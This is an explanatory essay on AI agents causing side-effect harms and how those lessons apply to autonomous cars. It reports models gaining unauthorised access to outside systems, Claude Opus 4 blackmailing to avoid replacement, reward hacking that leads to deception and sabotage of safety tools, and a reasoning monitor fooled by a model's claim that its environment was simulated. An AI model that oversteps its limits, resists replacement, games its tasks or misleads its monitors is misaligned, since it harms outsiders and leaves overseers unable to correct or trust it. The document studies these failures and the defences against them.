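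Anthropic judges that these cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the incidents it reported in July and September, when Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers during cybersecurity exercises. As Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) explains, a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the exercises connected to the internet. The models had been told that they had no internet access.

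An ordinary fault therefore made the harm possible, but in its September assessment Anthropic also blamed two failings in the models. One was recklessness, which it described as a willingness to take harmful actions "in the narrow pursuit of a task". The other was a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way justified continuing. The most worrying model, Claude Mythos 5, kept concluding that its surroundings were simulated despite strong evidence that they were real. When researchers reran parts of the exercise with clearer signs that the systems were real, it still went ahead, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

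The assessment found no sign that the models had any goal beyond the exercise, and they didn't try to hide what they had done. This fits the argument about side effects better than fears of an AI system with ambitions of its own. In August 2026, METR similarly concluded that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test would score them.

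Anthropic has also published case studies that don't fit that pattern, in which models acted against a user's instructions to pursue goals the user had not given them, such as protecting another model.

### How often it happens

Reward hacking is much more common on some tasks than on others. In METR's 2025 study, o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on one set of tasks and in about 30% on another, where it could see the program that scored it. Anthropic said in *Introducing Claude 4* (2025) that its two new models were 65% less likely than the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7 to use shortcuts or loopholes on tasks prone to them.

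Measurements from 2026 cover a wider range of harmful actions. The first two rows below come from *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview. The third comes from the September assessment, in which Anthropic recreated part of the most serious incident.

| What the test measured | Earlier model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Failures in a test of reckless actions | Opus 4.5: 25% | Mythos Preview: 0.8% |
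| Destructive actions when testers had written the start of the model's response | Opus 4.6: 40–48% | Mythos Preview: 18–25% |
| A severely harmful action in the recreated exercise | Mythos 5: about 80% | Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1: about 30% |

The rows describe different tests, so their percentages can't be compared across rows. Within each row, the newer model did better. But a later model won't necessarily do as well, as shown by the record of Mythos 5, which came out after Mythos Preview. Anthropic is also cautious about the 30% figure because the newer models took the harmful action only after stating, correctly in this case, that the exercise was simulated.

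These tests put models under unusual pressure, and the rates are far lower in ordinary use. *Reckless Agentic Behavior* reports that Anthropic's monitoring found models getting around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of their responses, which could still be up to 100 in every million. Anthropic also searched about 481 million records of its models' work and found only four incidents as serious as those in the cybersecurity exercises. Most of the records, though, contained no sign that the models had internet access, which they would have needed to do the same.

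The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found a much higher rate in its own exercise. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), also by Anthropic, reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, or 21%. The testers had deliberately allowed internet access, and Anthropic's usual safeguards were off.

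These results don't show that models become steadily more harmful as they become more capable. Mythos 5 behaved worse than weaker models, but Mythos 5.1 behaved better than Mythos 5, and one of Anthropic's smallest models sent the false tip. Training seems to affect how willing a model is to cause harm, and capability affects how much harm it can do. For example, a model that couldn't break into a company's computers would have done no harm in the cybersecurity exercises, however reckless it was.

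The wording of the goal also matters. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* describes tests from February 2026 in which Claude Opus 4.6 manipulated or deceived other participants when testers pushed it to optimise a narrow goal. This is close to what Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield would predict, because an instruction to care about only one thing cancels the unwritten terms that normally restrain a worker.

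Developers can also block harmful actions directly, much as RSS forbids certain manoeuvres. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes software that detects when a model is trying to escape a test environment or has unexpectedly gained internet access. The software stops the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person.

### What carries over to cars

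The agents' behavior confirms the theory's claim that a system with no hostile purpose can still harm outsiders when completing its task involves harming them, which applies directly to driving. It also shows that banning one method encourages a system to look for others, so a rule for cars has to describe the danger itself rather than one way of creating it.

Other findings transfer less easily because an agent can do much more than a car. A model with a web browser can use the same few tools to contact a police force, open an account or run software on somebody else's computer, so its developers can't list the possible harms in advance. A car's developers have far fewer harms to consider, and they can check whether each manoeuvre endangers someone nearby.

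Agents also pursue their goals for longer. Each run in the September assessment involved 10 to 34 hours of active work, during which a model could try one approach, fail and try another. Even the shortest run lasted thousands of times longer than a typical driving plan, which covers a few seconds. A car replans constantly, but it doesn't usually continue a strategy from one junction to the next.

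The third difference is that language models learn from human writing, which makes some of their behaviour hard to interpret. In 2025 Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 in a fictional company whose emails suggested that the model would soon be replaced. The Jerusalem Post reports that it resorted to blackmail and similar misconduct in up to 96% of the tested scenarios. This resembles Russell's coffee robot protecting its switch, but Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that the company traces the behaviour to internet text that portrays AI as evil and intent on survival. If that is right, the model was partly imitating stories from its training, and the test is weaker evidence that any capable system would protect itself. The blackmail has not reappeared in Anthropic's tests since Haiku 4.5, which later sent the false tip.

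Human writing may also explain why a model that learns to cheat starts to misbehave in other ways. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes an Anthropic study from November 2025 in which an experimental model trained on real programming tasks began to hide its intentions and sabotage safety tools, although nobody had trained it to do either. The study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, found that this behavior began when the model learned to cheat on the tasks. The deception and sabotage largely stopped when researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, even though the model kept cheating. A likely reason is that in human writing, people who cheat often do other bad things too. A driving policy trained only on positions and speeds has not learned this association, so exploiting a loophole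 in its traffic-light penalty is unlikely to teach it to deceive its developers.

That difference is shrinking, because some driving systems now use language models. NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1, for example, writes out its reasoning before it chooses a path. A model like this may have learned from its training text that drivers shouldn't force each other into barriers, which a policy trained only on traffic data would have to learn from crashes or penalties. But it may also write a persuasive excuse for dangerous driving. When Anthropic tested software that reads a model's reasoning to catch dangerous behaviour, the software missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated. Developers who use written reasoning to check a car should therefore also measure what the car does to the vehicles around it.
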